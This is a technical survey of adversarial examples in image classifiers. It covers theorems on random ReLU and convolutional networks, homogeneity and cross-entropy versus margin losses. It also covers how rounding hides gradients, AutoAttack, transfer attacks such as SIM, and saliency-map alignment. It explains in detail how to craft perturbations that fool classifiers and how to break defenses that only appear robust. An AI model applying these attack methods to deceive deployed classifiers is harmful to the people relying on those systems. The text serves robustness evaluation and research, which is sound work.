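The theorems in this area concern an arbitrary fixed input x ≠ 0 and a bias-free network whose weights are drawn independently from Gaussian distributions with mean zero. The sign of the network's single output gives the class. Because the network is homogeneous in both its input and its weights, their scales can be chosen for convenience without changing the ratio between the perturbation and the input. Daniely and Schacham point this out, as do Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*. Here the input has length √d, and the weights are scaled so that typical preactivations are about 1.

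At a fixed depth, the output and the gradient norm are then both of constant size, so the linearized distance is too, while the input has norm √d. The hard part of each proof is showing that this estimate is about right, because the gradient could shrink or turn before the perturbed input reaches the boundary.

Daniely and Schacham show that the gradient cannot shrink too much if each layer is much narrower than the one before:

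- With high probability, |f(x)| is at most √(log d).
- At any input, the gradient is the product of the weight matrices after deleting the columns that belong to inactive neurons.
- A wide random matrix with few rows remains "surjective" even after the loss of many columns: it maps the unit ball onto a set that contains a ball of some constant radius c.
- Within a distance of order √(log d) from x, too few neurons switch off to destroy this property, so the norm of the gradient stays above a positive constant.
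- Moving downhill along the gradient over that distance therefore changes f by more than √(log d) and flips its sign.

The resulting perturbation has length ‖x‖/√d up to logarithmic factors. The gradient's direction may change along the way, so the proof follows it continuously, using gradient flow, instead of taking a single straight step.

Daniely and Schacham also tested networks of depth 2 to 8, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, trained to distinguish odd from even MNIST digits. They scaled all digits to length 28 and searched for adversarial examples by gradient descent on 1,000 of them. For most, they found one within a few units of the original digit. This matches the theorem's order of magnitude, ‖x‖/√d, which is 1 here, even though the networks were trained and their hidden layers did not become narrower.

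Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, prove that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example when the network has a single, wide hidden layer. This works because a short step switches few neurons. A neuron with a random weight vector switches on or off between x and x + δ with probability equal to the angle between these points divided by 180°. For d = 784 and a step of length 1, the angle is about 2°, so only about 1% of the neurons switch. The gradient therefore barely changes, and the network is almost linear over the whole step.

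This calculation assumes that δ does not depend on the weights, but an attacker chooses δ from the gradient. Bubeck and colleagues therefore bound the change in the gradient for all short steps at once. A bound over so many directions works only if the number of neurons grows more slowly than exponentially in a power of d.

In their experiments on random networks, the average gradient norm stayed roughly constant as d and the width grew, and so did the average multiple of the gradient needed to flip the sign. The perturbation therefore became shorter relative to the input, whose length was √d. The same happened in networks with up to six hidden layers. They also report that every sign flipped in networks with one hidden layer once d and the width exceeded 50. This is weaker evidence, because they allowed steps of up to 20 times the gradient, which at d = 50 is about twice the length of the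 input.

Bubeck and colleagues add that, for ReLU, the same perturbation direction works for different inputs. Since ReLU(t) = t/2 + |t|/2, a network with one hidden layer is the sum of a linear function and a function that takes the same value at x and −x. The linear part has the same gradient everywhere, and a step along that gradient changes the score at almost the same rate from any typical input.

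For deep networks, Bartlett and colleagues prove that a single step along the gradient, of length at most a constant times √(log(1/δ)/d) relative to the input, flips the sign with probability at least 1 − δ. They write the change in the gradient between two nearby inputs as a sum with one term for each layer whose neurons switch. Each term is small if no layer is too narrow, since a narrow layer limits how many directions the later layers can distinguish.

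The proof assumes impractically wide layers. The narrowest must have at least (Cℓ log d_max)^{240ℓ} neurons, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max is the largest width and C is a constant. Even with ℓ = 1 and C = 1, a network whose widest layer has 1,000 neurons would need more than 10²⁰⁰ neurons in its narrowest. Bubeck and colleagues' experiments are better evidence for networks of realistic size.

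The result also needs a limit on depth. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if the depth grows like a suitable power of d, a random ReLU network can be almost constant, which leaves no adversarial examples. For a homogeneous network, "almost constant" can only mean almost constant across inputs of equal length, because a homogeneous function that is constant everywhere is zero. One class's cone then contains almost every direction.

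De Palma and colleagues prove that in random ReLU networks, with or without biases, the distance from an input x to the decision boundary is with high probability at least ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, in the limit of infinite width. The same ratio holds when both lengths are measured in another standard norm. They also prove that an input can probably move a constant fraction of its length along any direction chosen in advance without changing class. An adversarial perturbation is therefore much shorter than random noise with the same effect.

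### Random convolutional networks

A convolutional layer reuses the same few weights across the image, so its weight matrix is much less random than a fully connected layer's. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, uses the geometry of high-dimensional space rather than studying the gradient.

Suppose that two classes are cones, each containing a substantial share of all directions. In high dimensions, almost every direction is then within an angle of about 1/√d radians of both classes, so a randomly oriented input is close to the boundary for any such network. Photographs are not randomly oriented, but random weights can have the same effect, because rotating the input is equivalent to applying the opposite rotation to the first layer's weights, and Gaussian weights are equally likely in every orientation.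 For a convolutional network, Daniely applies the same rotation to the channels at every position of the image.

This proves that adversarial examples exist but does not show how to find them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that a single gradient step finds one, at a distance of about ‖x‖/√d for inputs whose entries are mostly not close to zero. The proof splits the convolution into separate spatial frequencies, where it acts as a collection of small random matrices, and bounds how much each matrix can stretch its input. The proof requires a smooth activation function, but Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result also holds for ReLU.

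Both theorems require the number of channels, including input channels, to grow at least logarithmically with the size of the image. A color photograph has three input channels at any resolution, so neither theorem applies directly to standard image classifiers.

### What comes from homogeneity and what from randomness

Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, provide the best test of whether homogeneity is necessary. They prove that a gradient step flips the sign of the output in fully connected random networks of fixed depth with almost any activation function, including sigmoids. Their theorem has no upper limit on the width. They show that the network is nearly linear in the direction of the gradient, rather than in every direction.

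For one hidden layer, they split the gradient into a part parallel to x and a part perpendicular to it. The activation pattern at x depends only on the weights' components along x. The perpendicular components are independent of the pattern, so they remain random even when the pattern is known. If x has length √d, the parallel part of the gradient has length of order 1/√d and the perpendicular part has length of order 1.

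By Euler's identity, the output of a homogeneous network at x is √d times the signed length of the parallel part, so the perpendicular part contributes nothing to it. But the perpendicular part is about √d times as long as the parallel part, so it determines almost all of an attack's direction.

With other activation functions, the gradient still has a small parallel part and a large perpendicular part, but the parallel part no longer determines the output. The scale of the input also matters. Montanari and Wu give the example of ReLU(t − 1), a ReLU with a bias of −1. If the input is much shorter than √d, every preactivation is far below the threshold, so all neurons are off and a small perturbation has no effect.

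The steps of the argument for a bias-free ReLU network therefore have different origins:

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| The relative distance is the same for every input length and weight variance | homogeneity |
| The linearized distance is ‖x‖ · \|cos φ\| | homogeneity, through Euler's identity |
| \|cos φ\| is about 1/√d | random weights |
| The gradient changes little before the sign flips | random weights and wide layers |

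The table below lists the assumptions of the six theorems. All of them concern networks whose depth stays fixed as d grows.

| Theorem | Layers and activation | Condition on widths | Way to find the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | fully connected, ReLU | each layer much narrower than the last | gradient flow |
| Bubeck and colleagues | one hidden layer, ReLU | from about d log² d to about exp(d^0.24) neurons | one gradient step |
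| Bartlett and colleagues | fully connected, ReLU | narrowest layer above a power of the logarithm of the widest | one gradient step |
| Montanari and Wu | fully connected, almost any activation | widths must grow, at any rate | one gradient step |
| Daniely | convolutional, ReLU | channels grow faster than the logarithm of the input size | none given |
| Daniely and Mehalel | convolutional, smooth | channels do not increase much from layer to layer | one gradient step |

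### Trained networks

Training makes the weights depend on the data, so none of these theorems covers a trained classifier. Adversarial distances can keep the same order of magnitude after training, though. De Palma and colleagues trained small residual networks on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The adversarial distances were close to those of random networks with the same architecture on MNIST test images, and smaller by roughly a factor of three on CIFAR-10.

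Small distances can also result from training rather than from the data. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi et al., 2023) studies a case where a robust classifier exists but training finds a fragile one. The data consist of k clusters in d dimensions, whose centers have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the clusters are far apart. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes.

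A robust network for these data has one hidden neuron per cluster, with a weight vector that points toward the cluster's center and a bias of −2. Near each cluster, only that cluster's neuron is active. Changing the class then requires a perturbation longer than √d/8, which is a constant fraction of the distance between clusters.

Frei and colleagues study gradient flow on ReLU networks with one hidden layer and hidden biases, trained on a standard classification loss until they classify every training example correctly with a small enough loss. They prove that as training continues, the weights approach a direction in which the network classifies new examples well. But they also prove that if both classes contain a constant fraction of the clusters, a perturbation of length at most of order √(d/k) changes the predicted class of almost every new example. The same perturbation, up to sign,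 works for all these inputs and for every network that this training could produce.

The trained network is fragile because it responds to all the clusters at once. A linear classifier that sums the centers of one class and subtracts those of the other has the same weakness. An attacker can move the input slightly toward each center of the wrong class, and the k small effects add up. In the robust network, the biases keep the other neurons off, so these small movements have no effect.

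The networks in this theorem are homogeneous in their weights but, because of their hidden biases, generally not in their input. Deleting the biases from the robust network makes it homogeneous in its input too. If the centers are exactly perpendicular and the other class has K clusters, a short calculation then gives a distance of √(d/(1 + K)) from a center to the other class. With d = 10,000 and K = 50, the distance is about 14, compared with an input length of 100.

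A deeper bias-free network can still be robust on these data. It can compute the largest dot product of x with a positive-class center and subtract the largest dot product with a negative-class center. An attacker then gains nothing by moving toward many centers at once, and the distance is √(d/2), or about 71 in the same example. Homogeneity alone therefore does not make adversarial perturbations small.

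Even when training does approach the most robust classifier, it may take extremely long. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analyze the network

f(x) = ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂)

with one training example at −1 and another, of the opposite class, at 1. The best possible boundary is at 0, which is a distance of 1 from both. They prove that gradient descent moves the boundary toward 0, but for almost all starting weights the remaining error shrinks only like 1/ln t after t steps. Halving the error therefore requires squaring the number of steps. If it were 0.1 after a thousand steps, it would reach 0.05 after a million and 0.025 after a trillion.

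The biases make the boundary approach 0 slowly. Late in training, it is at (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂), where the numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights and the denominator grows only logarithmically. Without biases, the boundary would be at exactly 0 as soon as the network classified both examples correctly, because the only cones on a line are its two halves. This advantage depends on where the data lie. If the two examples were at 1 and 3, a bias-free network could not separate them.

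The activation function can also affect which classifier training finds. Smorodinsky and colleagues cite Min and Vidal's proof that, on clustered data, gradient flow does lead to robust networks with one hidden layer if they use a polynomial version of the ReLU instead of the ordinary one.

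## How does input scaling affect gradient-based attacks?

Brightening an image doesn't change the Jacobian of a bias-free network, but it can change the gradient an attack follows, because attacks differentiate a loss computed from the logits. If the loss is a difference of logits, the attack's direction stays the same. With cross-entropy, the standard training loss, the gradient at a correctly classified image shrinks roughly exponentially as the image gets brighter, and its direction can change.

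### Margin losses

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every feature by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient:

x + ε · sign(∇loss(x)).

A margin loss is the highest logit among the wrong classes, f_r, minus the logit of the correct class, f_y. It is positive when the network misclassifies the input, so the attacker tries to raise it. Its gradient is ∇f_r − ∇f_y. In a bias-free ReLU network, scaling the input x by α > 0 changes neither the order of the logits nor the Jacobian, so this gradient is the same at αx as at x.

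In the running example, raising the loss means lowering f. The gradient of f is (−2, 7), so FGSM moves in the direction (1, −1), and each unit of ε lowers f by 9. The class flips at ε = 1/9 for the input (3, 1), where f is 1, and at ε = 2/9 for (6, 2), where f is 2.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger attack, takes many small steps of this kind and moves the input back whenever it is more than ε from the original. If we multiply the input, ε and the step size by α, every point that PGD visits is also multiplied by α, as long as no pixel reaches its limit. If the step size stays fixed instead, the steps on a dim image are larger relative to the distance the attack has to cover.

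### Cross-entropy

The cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the softmax probability of the correct class. Written with logits, it is log Σ_j e^{f_j} − f_y. Differentiating the first term gives each ∇f_j the weight p_j, and since the probabilities add up to 1,

∇loss(x) = Σ_j p_j (∇f_j − ∇f_y).

The attack gradient pushes the input toward each rival class, weighted by that class's probability. At αx, a bias-free network has the logits αf(x) and the same Jacobian as at x, so only the weights change, to p = softmax(αf(x)). Scaling the input by α therefore has the same effect on the attack's direction as dividing the softmax temperature by α. The gradient's length differs between the two cases, because dividing the temperature by α at a fixed x also multiplies the gradient by α.

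With two classes, there is only one other class, so scaling the input can change only the loss gradient's length. If the running example has logits f and 0, this length is (1 − p_y) · ‖∇f‖. At (3, 1) it is 0.269 · 7.28 ≈ 1.96, and at (30, 10) it is 0.0000454 · 7.28 ≈ 0.00033. In exact arithmetic, FGSM is unaffected because it uses only the gradient's signs. If the network misclassifies the input, scaling it up instead brings the gradient closer to its full length of 7.28.

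With more classes, the direction can change too. Suppose we add a third class with the logit −8x₁ + 23x₂. At (3, 1), the logits are 1, 0 and −1. The second class pulls with (2, −7) and the third with (−6, 16), at every scale. The weights change as follows:

| Input | Loss gradient | FGSM direction | Smallest successful ε | The same, divided by α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.1), α = 0.1 | (−1.14, 2.48) | (−1, 1) | 0.0091 | 0.091 |
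| (3, 1), α = 1 | (−0.051, −0.273) | (−1, −1) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (30, 10), α = 10 | (0.00009, −0.00032) | (1, −1) | 1.11 | 0.111 |

On the dim input, the runner-up and the third class have nearly equal weights, so the third class's larger gradient dominates. At (3, 1), the two classes' contributions almost cancel, and FGSM needs about twice the relative step. As α grows, the ratio of the runner-up's weight to the third class's grows exponentially, and the gradient turns toward the runner-up.

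The second-place class isn't always the easiest to reach. Here the third class trails by 2 and the second by 1, but an attack aimed at the third closes the gap at a rate of 22 per unit of ε, compared with 9 for the second, so it helps to try several target classes. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, compared an attack that targets nine classes in turn with one that accepts any wrong class. The targeted attack left fewer correct predictions for 35 of the 36 color-image classifiers they tested.

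### How rounding can make a network look robust

At (60, 20) in the two-class example, f is 20, so the probability of the correct class is 2 × 10⁻⁹ below 1. The largest 32-bit number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the computer stores the probability as exactly 1. The computed gradient is then exactly zero, and its sign is also zero, so FGSM and PGD do not move the input. The network appears robust at any ε, although a step of 20/9 ≈ 2.2 in the direction (1, −1) reaches the boundary.

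With three or more classes, rounding can also distort the gradient. If 1 − p_y rounds to zero but the other classes' tiny probabilities do not, the gradient keeps the terms that raise the other classes' logits but loses the term that lowers the correct one.

Limits on pixel values usually prevent an image from becoming 20 times as bright. But multiplying the last layer's weights by 20 has the same effect on the logits without moving any class boundary. Any classifier with large logits therefore faces this danger, with or without biases.

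An early case was defensive distillation, which trains a network at a softmax temperature T and then uses it at temperature 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that this makes the logits, which are the inputs to the softmax, T times larger, so that gradients round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. An attacker can prevent this by dividing the logits by T or by using them without the softmax. Some older attacks still failed after the division, so rounding was not the only reason these attacks failed.

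*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) uses similar rescaling against a later defense that weights training examples differently. Multiplying the logits by a constant before the softmax strengthened the gradient. The constant does not change the predicted class, so adversarial examples found this way also work on the original network.

Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero when they used the original logits of a published CIFAR-10 defense. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective. In their full evaluation, a cross-entropy attack left the classifier with 79.67% accuracy, barely below its 81.30% on clean images. A combination of attacks reduced accuracy to 40.22%.

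Weak gradients can be hard to tell from real robustness. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports that models trained at high temperatures resist PGD. It attributes this partly to smaller updates and partly to a gradient that points toward all the wrong classes at once. Both are properties of the loss, and the attacker can change the loss, which is a reason to repeat the test with a margin loss or rescaled logits.

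### Losses that ignore the size of the logits

Croce and Hein's remedy is the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − max_{j≠y} z_j) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all logits by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the loss unchanged. The denominator uses the third-largest logit because with the second-largest the loss would be −1 at every correctly classified input and would have no gradient. The DLR loss therefore requires at least three classes.

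In a bias-free network, the DLR loss has degree 0 in the input, so by the earlier rule its gradient at αx is 1/α times its gradient at x and is perpendicular to the input. In the three-class example, the loss is −1/2 at every scale, and its gradient is (2.5, −7.5) at (3, 1) and (0.25, −0.75) at (30, 10). The DLR gradient keeps its direction and becomes ten times shorter, whereas the cross-entropy gradient becomes about 840 times shorter.

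Other methods achieve the same invariance differently. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), also by Croce and Hein, proves that multiplying all logits by a positive constant doesn't change the output of its attack, FAB. FAB looks for the smallest successful perturbation and uses gradients of logit differences, so it never computes a softmax. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) bases its loss on the cosine of an angle, which stays between −1 and 1 however large the weights become.

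Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack: PGD with automatic step sizes on the cross-entropy loss, the same PGD method on a targeted DLR loss, a targeted version of FAB, and a random search that uses no gradients. AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy under attack for all but one of 49 deterministic defenses, and by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. In the worst single failure, the cross-entropy attack left a model with 89.48% accuracy, while the targeted DLR attack reduced the same model's accuracy to zero.

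According to Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, AutoAttack has since become the de facto standard. Their own attack keeps cross-entropy but first multiplies the logits by t/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the top two logits, and treats this factor as a constant when computing the gradient. An earlier version fixed t at 1, and the new one recalculates t at every step to limit the relative rounding error.

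In a bias-free network, the input's scale cancels out of these rescaled logits, so the attack direction is the same at αx as at x, though it isn't necessarily a good direction. In the three-class example, Δ is 1 at (3, 1), so the version with t = 1 uses the weights from the middle row of the table at every scale, and that row has the least efficient step.

Yu and colleagues tested their loss on what appears to be the same CIFAR-10 defense. Accuracy was 79.12% under attack with plain cross-entropy, 45.10% with the DLR loss, 40.12% with the rescaled loss and 40.07% with a simple margin loss. Their attack took 100 iterations, compared with at least 4,900 for AutoAttack, and came within 0.4 percentage points of it on most of the CIFAR-10 models. But on one of them, it left 47.05% accuracy where AutoAttack left 39.76%. An attack with a good loss is a quick first test, but it doesn't replace a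 varied set of attacks.

Cross-entropy has a related problem in targeted attacks, where the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. *S⁴ST* (2024) shows that the gradient vanishes as the network becomes confident in the target class. The attack has then succeeded on that network, but the perturbation may need further optimization to fool another one. A common remedy is to maximize the target's logit directly.

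### Averaging gradients over dimmed copies

Attackers who can't see a network's weights often compute a perturbation on a network of their own, the surrogate, and hope that it also fools the victim. Perturbations that work very well on the surrogate often transfer poorly. In 2020, Lin and colleagues proposed the scale-invariant method (SIM), which averages the loss gradients over m copies of the image, each half as bright as the last:

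(1/m) Σ_{i=0}^{m−1} ∇ₓ loss(x/2^i).

Lin and colleagues measured the average loss of four ImageNet classifiers on rescaled images and found it nearly flat for scale factors from 0.1 to 1.3, though they did not know why. They reasoned that if the loss hardly changes, each rescaled copy of an image can serve as an additional model to attack. At the time, the resulting attack beat existing ones against both ordinary classifiers and classifiers trained on adversarial examples.

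The name "scale-invariant method" (SIM) suggests homogeneity, and later papers often state without explanation that scaling the input preserves a network's output or loss. Wang, Wu and Chen (2022), in *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning*, write that networks "can preserve output" when x becomes x/2^m. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes SIM as relying on a "loss preservation property." A homogeneous network would preserve the predicted class under this scaling, but not the logits or the loss.

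Suppose a bias-free classifier with 1,000 classes gives the correct class a lead of 12 over every other class. The cross-entropy loss is 0.006 at full brightness, 1.25 at half brightness and 5.7 at a tenth. Random guessing would give 6.9. To keep the loss below 0.1 at a tenth of the brightness, the lead at full brightness would have to be about 92. *Exploiting Invariance in Training Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gives another example of this behavior being unwelcome. If a network made of linear layers and ReLUs predicts the size of a box around an object, brightening the image enlarges the box.

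So homogeneity predicts that the loss will change as the input is scaled, except when the logits are extremely far apart. Lin and colleagues suggested that batch normalization might explain the flat loss, but this is unlikely, since at test time it uses stored statistics and can't adjust to a darker image. A simpler possibility is that the classifiers learned to tolerate changes in exposure, because photographs vary in brightness.

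The flatness isn't universal, either, since Geng and colleagues' ordinary classifiers lost accuracy on dimmed images. Preprocessing may explain some of the difference, because when pixel values run from −1 to 1, halving them fades the image toward gray.

### Why the copies help

Homogeneity alone can't explain SIM's success. In a bias-free network, every scaled copy of the input has the same Jacobian. With a margin loss, each copy contributes the same gradient multiplied by 1/2^i, so the average has the same direction as the original gradient and SIM has no effect. The direction is also unchanged with cross-entropy and two classes. With more classes, the copies' gradients differ, apart from scale, only in how they weight the competing classes.

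In the three-class example, averaging the gradient over five scaled copies of the input (30, 10) makes it about 100 times longer, because the dimmer copies have less extreme probabilities. The longer gradient would help against rounding, but the FGSM direction is still (1, −1), as it was without the copies. These deductions from the definition of homogeneity suggest that SIM's gain on real networks comes largely from the ways those networks are not homogeneous.

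Hidden biases are an obvious candidate. By the joint scaling rule, using a dimmed copy is like using a different surrogate with the same weights but larger biases. In the running example with a bias of −2, the gradient is (−2, 7) at the input (9, 3), but it is (1, 1) at every dimmed copy because the second ReLU is off there.

The influence of the dimmed copies depends on which image we differentiate with respect to. SIM uses the original image, which multiplies the i-th copy's gradient by 1/2^i. The five gradients then add up to about (−1.06, 7.94), and the attack still moves in the direction (1, −1). If we differentiate with respect to each copy instead, this factor disappears, the sum becomes (2, 11), and the attack moves in the direction (−1, −1). This step is worse on the surrogate, where it flips the class at 1.8 instead of 1, but it can be worthwhile if the new direction works on more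 networks.

Wang, Ying and colleagues (2023), in *Boost Adversarial Transferability by Uniform Scale and Mix Mask Method*, found that SIM's success rate falls when it uses too many scaled copies, which they attribute to the last copies being almost black. Setting a minimum brightness doesn't fully fix this if the scale factors still shrink exponentially, because most copies are then near the minimum and have similar gradients. They space the factors evenly instead. In a bias-free network with a margin loss, neither the number of copies nor their spacing would affect the attack.

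*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks SIM against newer methods. The methods attacked 1,000 images, using a ResNet-50 as the surrogate and changing each pixel by at most 16/255. The table gives the percentage of adversarial examples that each network misclassified. The average covers 13 networks and defenses, including the surrogate.

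| Attack | What it does | VGG-16 | Vision transformer | Adversarially trained | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | repeated FGSM with momentum | 57.9 | 14.5 | 40.6 | 38.3 |
| SIM | adds dimmed copies | 70.2 | 24.5 | 40.8 | 47.9 |
| DIM | resizes and pads | 71.0 | 27.5 | 41.4 | 49.6 |
| US-MM | evenly spaced brightness, mixed with other images | 90.1 | 37.5 | 44.0 | 63.9 |
| BSR | shuffles and rotates blocks | 96.8 | 54.3 | 44.8 | 74.0 |
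| OPS | many transformations plus random noise | 98.8 | 90.6 | 60.9 | 91.2 |

Dimmed copies help, but far less than transformations that rearrange the image, and they barely help against the adversarially trained network. MIG, another attack in the benchmark, uses integrated gradients instead of the gradient. With a black baseline, integrated gradients also average the gradient over dimmed copies of the image, and MIG had the same average success rate, 47.9%. For a logit of a bias-free network, this averaging would again add nothing.

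Wang, Ge and colleagues suggest that transforming the image makes the gradient vary and that averaging over many versions reduces this variance. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) describes the transformed images as an implicit ensemble of models, which makes the perturbation less dependent on a single surrogate. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) argues theoretically for using diverse surrogates and choosing perturbations that still work after small changes. All three explanations require copies whose gradients differ, and changing only the brightness can't produce such copies in a bias-free network with a margin loss.

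*The Scissors Effect* (2026) finds that transforming the input can reduce transfer when the surrogate is robust, and that resizing causes most of the reduction. A direct test of brightness scaling would be to train the same surrogate with and without biases and run SIM on both with a margin loss. If the argument above is right, the bias-free surrogate should gain nothing from the dimmed copies.

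## Do more robust networks have saliency maps that resemble the input?

On average they do. The gradient map of an ordinary image classifier looks like noise, but the photographed object is often recognizable in the map of a network that resists adversarial perturbations. Tsipras and colleagues noticed this in adversarially trained networks, which are trained to correctly classify adversarially perturbed versions of the training images.

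Etmann and colleagues proposed an explanation based on homogeneity. In a homogeneous classifier, the linearized distance to the nearest class boundary equals the alignment between the input and a gradient, so the two increase together. Biases loosen this connection, and the objects visible in the saliency maps probably have other causes too.

### From distance to alignment

A linear classifier assigns a class by the sign of its score ⟨w, x⟩. The shortest path from x to the decision boundary runs along w, so the adversarial distance is |⟨w, x⟩|/‖w‖. Since w is also the gradient of the score, this expression also equals the alignment. If x has length 1 and the entries of x and of w each average to zero, the alignment is the absolute correlation between the images x and w.

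For a ReLU network, getting from the adversarial distance to the alignment of a saliency map takes three steps:

1. Replace the adversarial distance with the linearized distance. This approximation doesn't require homogeneity.
2. Use Euler's identity to turn the linearized distance into the alignment of the margin's gradient. Only this step needs homogeneity.
3. Replace the margin's gradient with the gradient of the predicted class's logit, which is what a saliency map usually displays.

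Output biases leave the Jacobian scale-invariant, but they matter here because Euler's identity has to recover the margin itself. They cancel only if the two classes in the margin have equal output biases.

### How biases and single logits loosen the connection

Let h be the margin's gradient, g the gradient of the predicted class's logit, and ĥ and ĝ the same vectors scaled to length 1. Let c be the margin's bias term, from the decomposition of the output into an input term and a bias term. Etmann and colleagues prove that

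linearized distance ≤ |⟨x, ĥ⟩| + |c|/‖h‖ ≤ |⟨x, ĝ⟩| + ‖x‖·‖ĥ − ĝ‖ + |c|/‖h‖.

The last expression has three terms:

- |⟨x, ĝ⟩| is the alignment of the displayed map.
- |c|/‖h‖ is the contribution of the biases. At (9, 3) in the biased running example, the linearized distance is 1.24, of which the alignment accounts for 0.41 and the biases for the rest.
- ‖x‖·‖ĥ − ĝ‖ depends on the angle between the two gradients. At an angle of only 10°, it is already 0.17‖x‖, far more than a typical adversarial distance.

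If a network becomes much more robust, the sum of these terms has to rise, but any of the three could be responsible.

Even without biases, the map of a single logit can be misleading. Suppose the original running example has the logits f and 0. At (3, 1), the margin's gradient is (−2, 7), and its alignment is 0.137, which equals the adversarial distance. Adding 5x₁ − 6x₂ to both logits leaves the margin and all adversarial distances unchanged, but the first logit's gradient becomes (3, 1), which is identical to the input, and its alignment rises to 3.16.

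The cross-entropy loss is the same for these two networks because it depends only on differences between logits. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy, and suggests that robust classifiers resist such manipulation. I don't think this is true for the gradients of single logits, since adding the same function to every logit also leaves the loss on every attacked image unchanged.

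Etmann and colleagues also tried absorbing the bias term into the input. They move x along the margin's gradient to a point whose projection onto ĥ equals the linearized distance. But the gradient may be different at that point. For example, moving x from (9, 3) this way takes it to about (8.77, 3.79), where the second ReLU is off and the gradient is (1, 1) instead of (−2, 7).

### What the experiments found

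To obtain networks of varying robustness, Etmann and colleagues added a penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient and varied its weight. They trained 16 convolutional networks on MNIST, with weights from 10 to 180,000, and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with weights from 10⁴ to 10⁷. For each network, they created 1,000 adversarial examples from validation images. They used three attacks: a line search along the loss gradient, an iterative projected-gradient attack, and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the closest adversarial example. All three gave the same general pattern:

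| | ImageNet | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Median alignment as the median distance grows | keeps rising | rises, then levels off |
| Linearized distance and attack distance, image by image | high correlation | high correlation |
| Linearized distance and alignment, image by image | no visible correlation | high correlation |
| Share of \|⟨x, ĥ⟩\| in the first bound as robustness grows | from below 0.55 to almost 0.85 | dominant at first, then falls sharply |
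| Median input term relative to the median margin | from about 40% to almost 100% | near 100%, then below 50% |

(For the 40%, the paper's text names MNIST, but its figure shows that the number belongs to ImageNet.)

Linearization can't explain the missing correlation on ImageNet, since the linearized distance tracked the attack distance well. The remaining possible causes are the biases and the switch to a single logit. Etmann and colleagues say that their observations also hold for the margin's gradient, which would suggest that the biases are the cause. But this is hard to reconcile with the share of almost 0.85 in the most robust model. If that share is typical of individual images, the margin's alignment differs from the linearized distance by only about a fifth, and a correlation should be visible. In that model, the switch to a single logit seems the more likely cause.

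In the ImageNet model, the signed projection of the image onto the logit's gradient had a median of about zero, so it was negative for about half the images. In a homogeneous network, the projection would have the same sign as the logit, and the largest of 1,000 logits is rarely negative. Biases must therefore contribute much of the top logit. The median alignment rose because the projections spread out in both directions, not because the maps became more positively correlated with the images.

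On MNIST, the input term's share of the margin fell sharply when the median linearized distance reached about 2.4, and the alignment stopped rising at about the same point. Etmann and colleagues suggest that the penalty made larger bias terms necessary. This makes sense because a homogeneous network's margin is at most ‖x‖ times the length of its gradient, whereas biases can increase the margin without lengthening the gradient. For the earlier classifier x₁ + 10, the adversarial distance at x₁ = 1 is 11, but the alignment is 1.

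For ImageNet they conjecture the opposite effect: the penalty makes the networks more linear, which strengthens the connection between robustness and alignment.

The ImageNet series may cover only modest levels of robustness, because gradient penalties work poorly with ReLUs. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained a ResNet-50 with a similar penalty. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 6.82% with ReLUs and 30.00% with GELUs. With adversarial training, the activation function hardly mattered (31.60% with ReLUs and 32.64% with GELUs).

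### Alignment, resemblance and interpretability

Alignment seems too small to explain the resemblance people see between saliency maps and the input. A color image of 224 × 224 pixels with values around 0.5 has a length of about 194. Suppose a homogeneous network is robust enough that changing the class takes a perturbation of length 3. If the linear estimate is accurate, the cosine between the image and the margin's gradient is 3/194, about 0.015. That is six times the typical value for a random direction, but still too weak a correlation for anyone to see.

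When people see a resemblance between a saliency map and the input, they may be seeing outlines. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues correlated the logarithm of the saliency at each pixel with the logarithm of the edge strength there. The average correlation was −0.45 for an ordinary image transformer and +0.56 for an adversarially trained one. A map can trace an object's outline and still be almost perpendicular to the image, because the outline depends only on the size of the map's entries, while alignment also depends on their signs.

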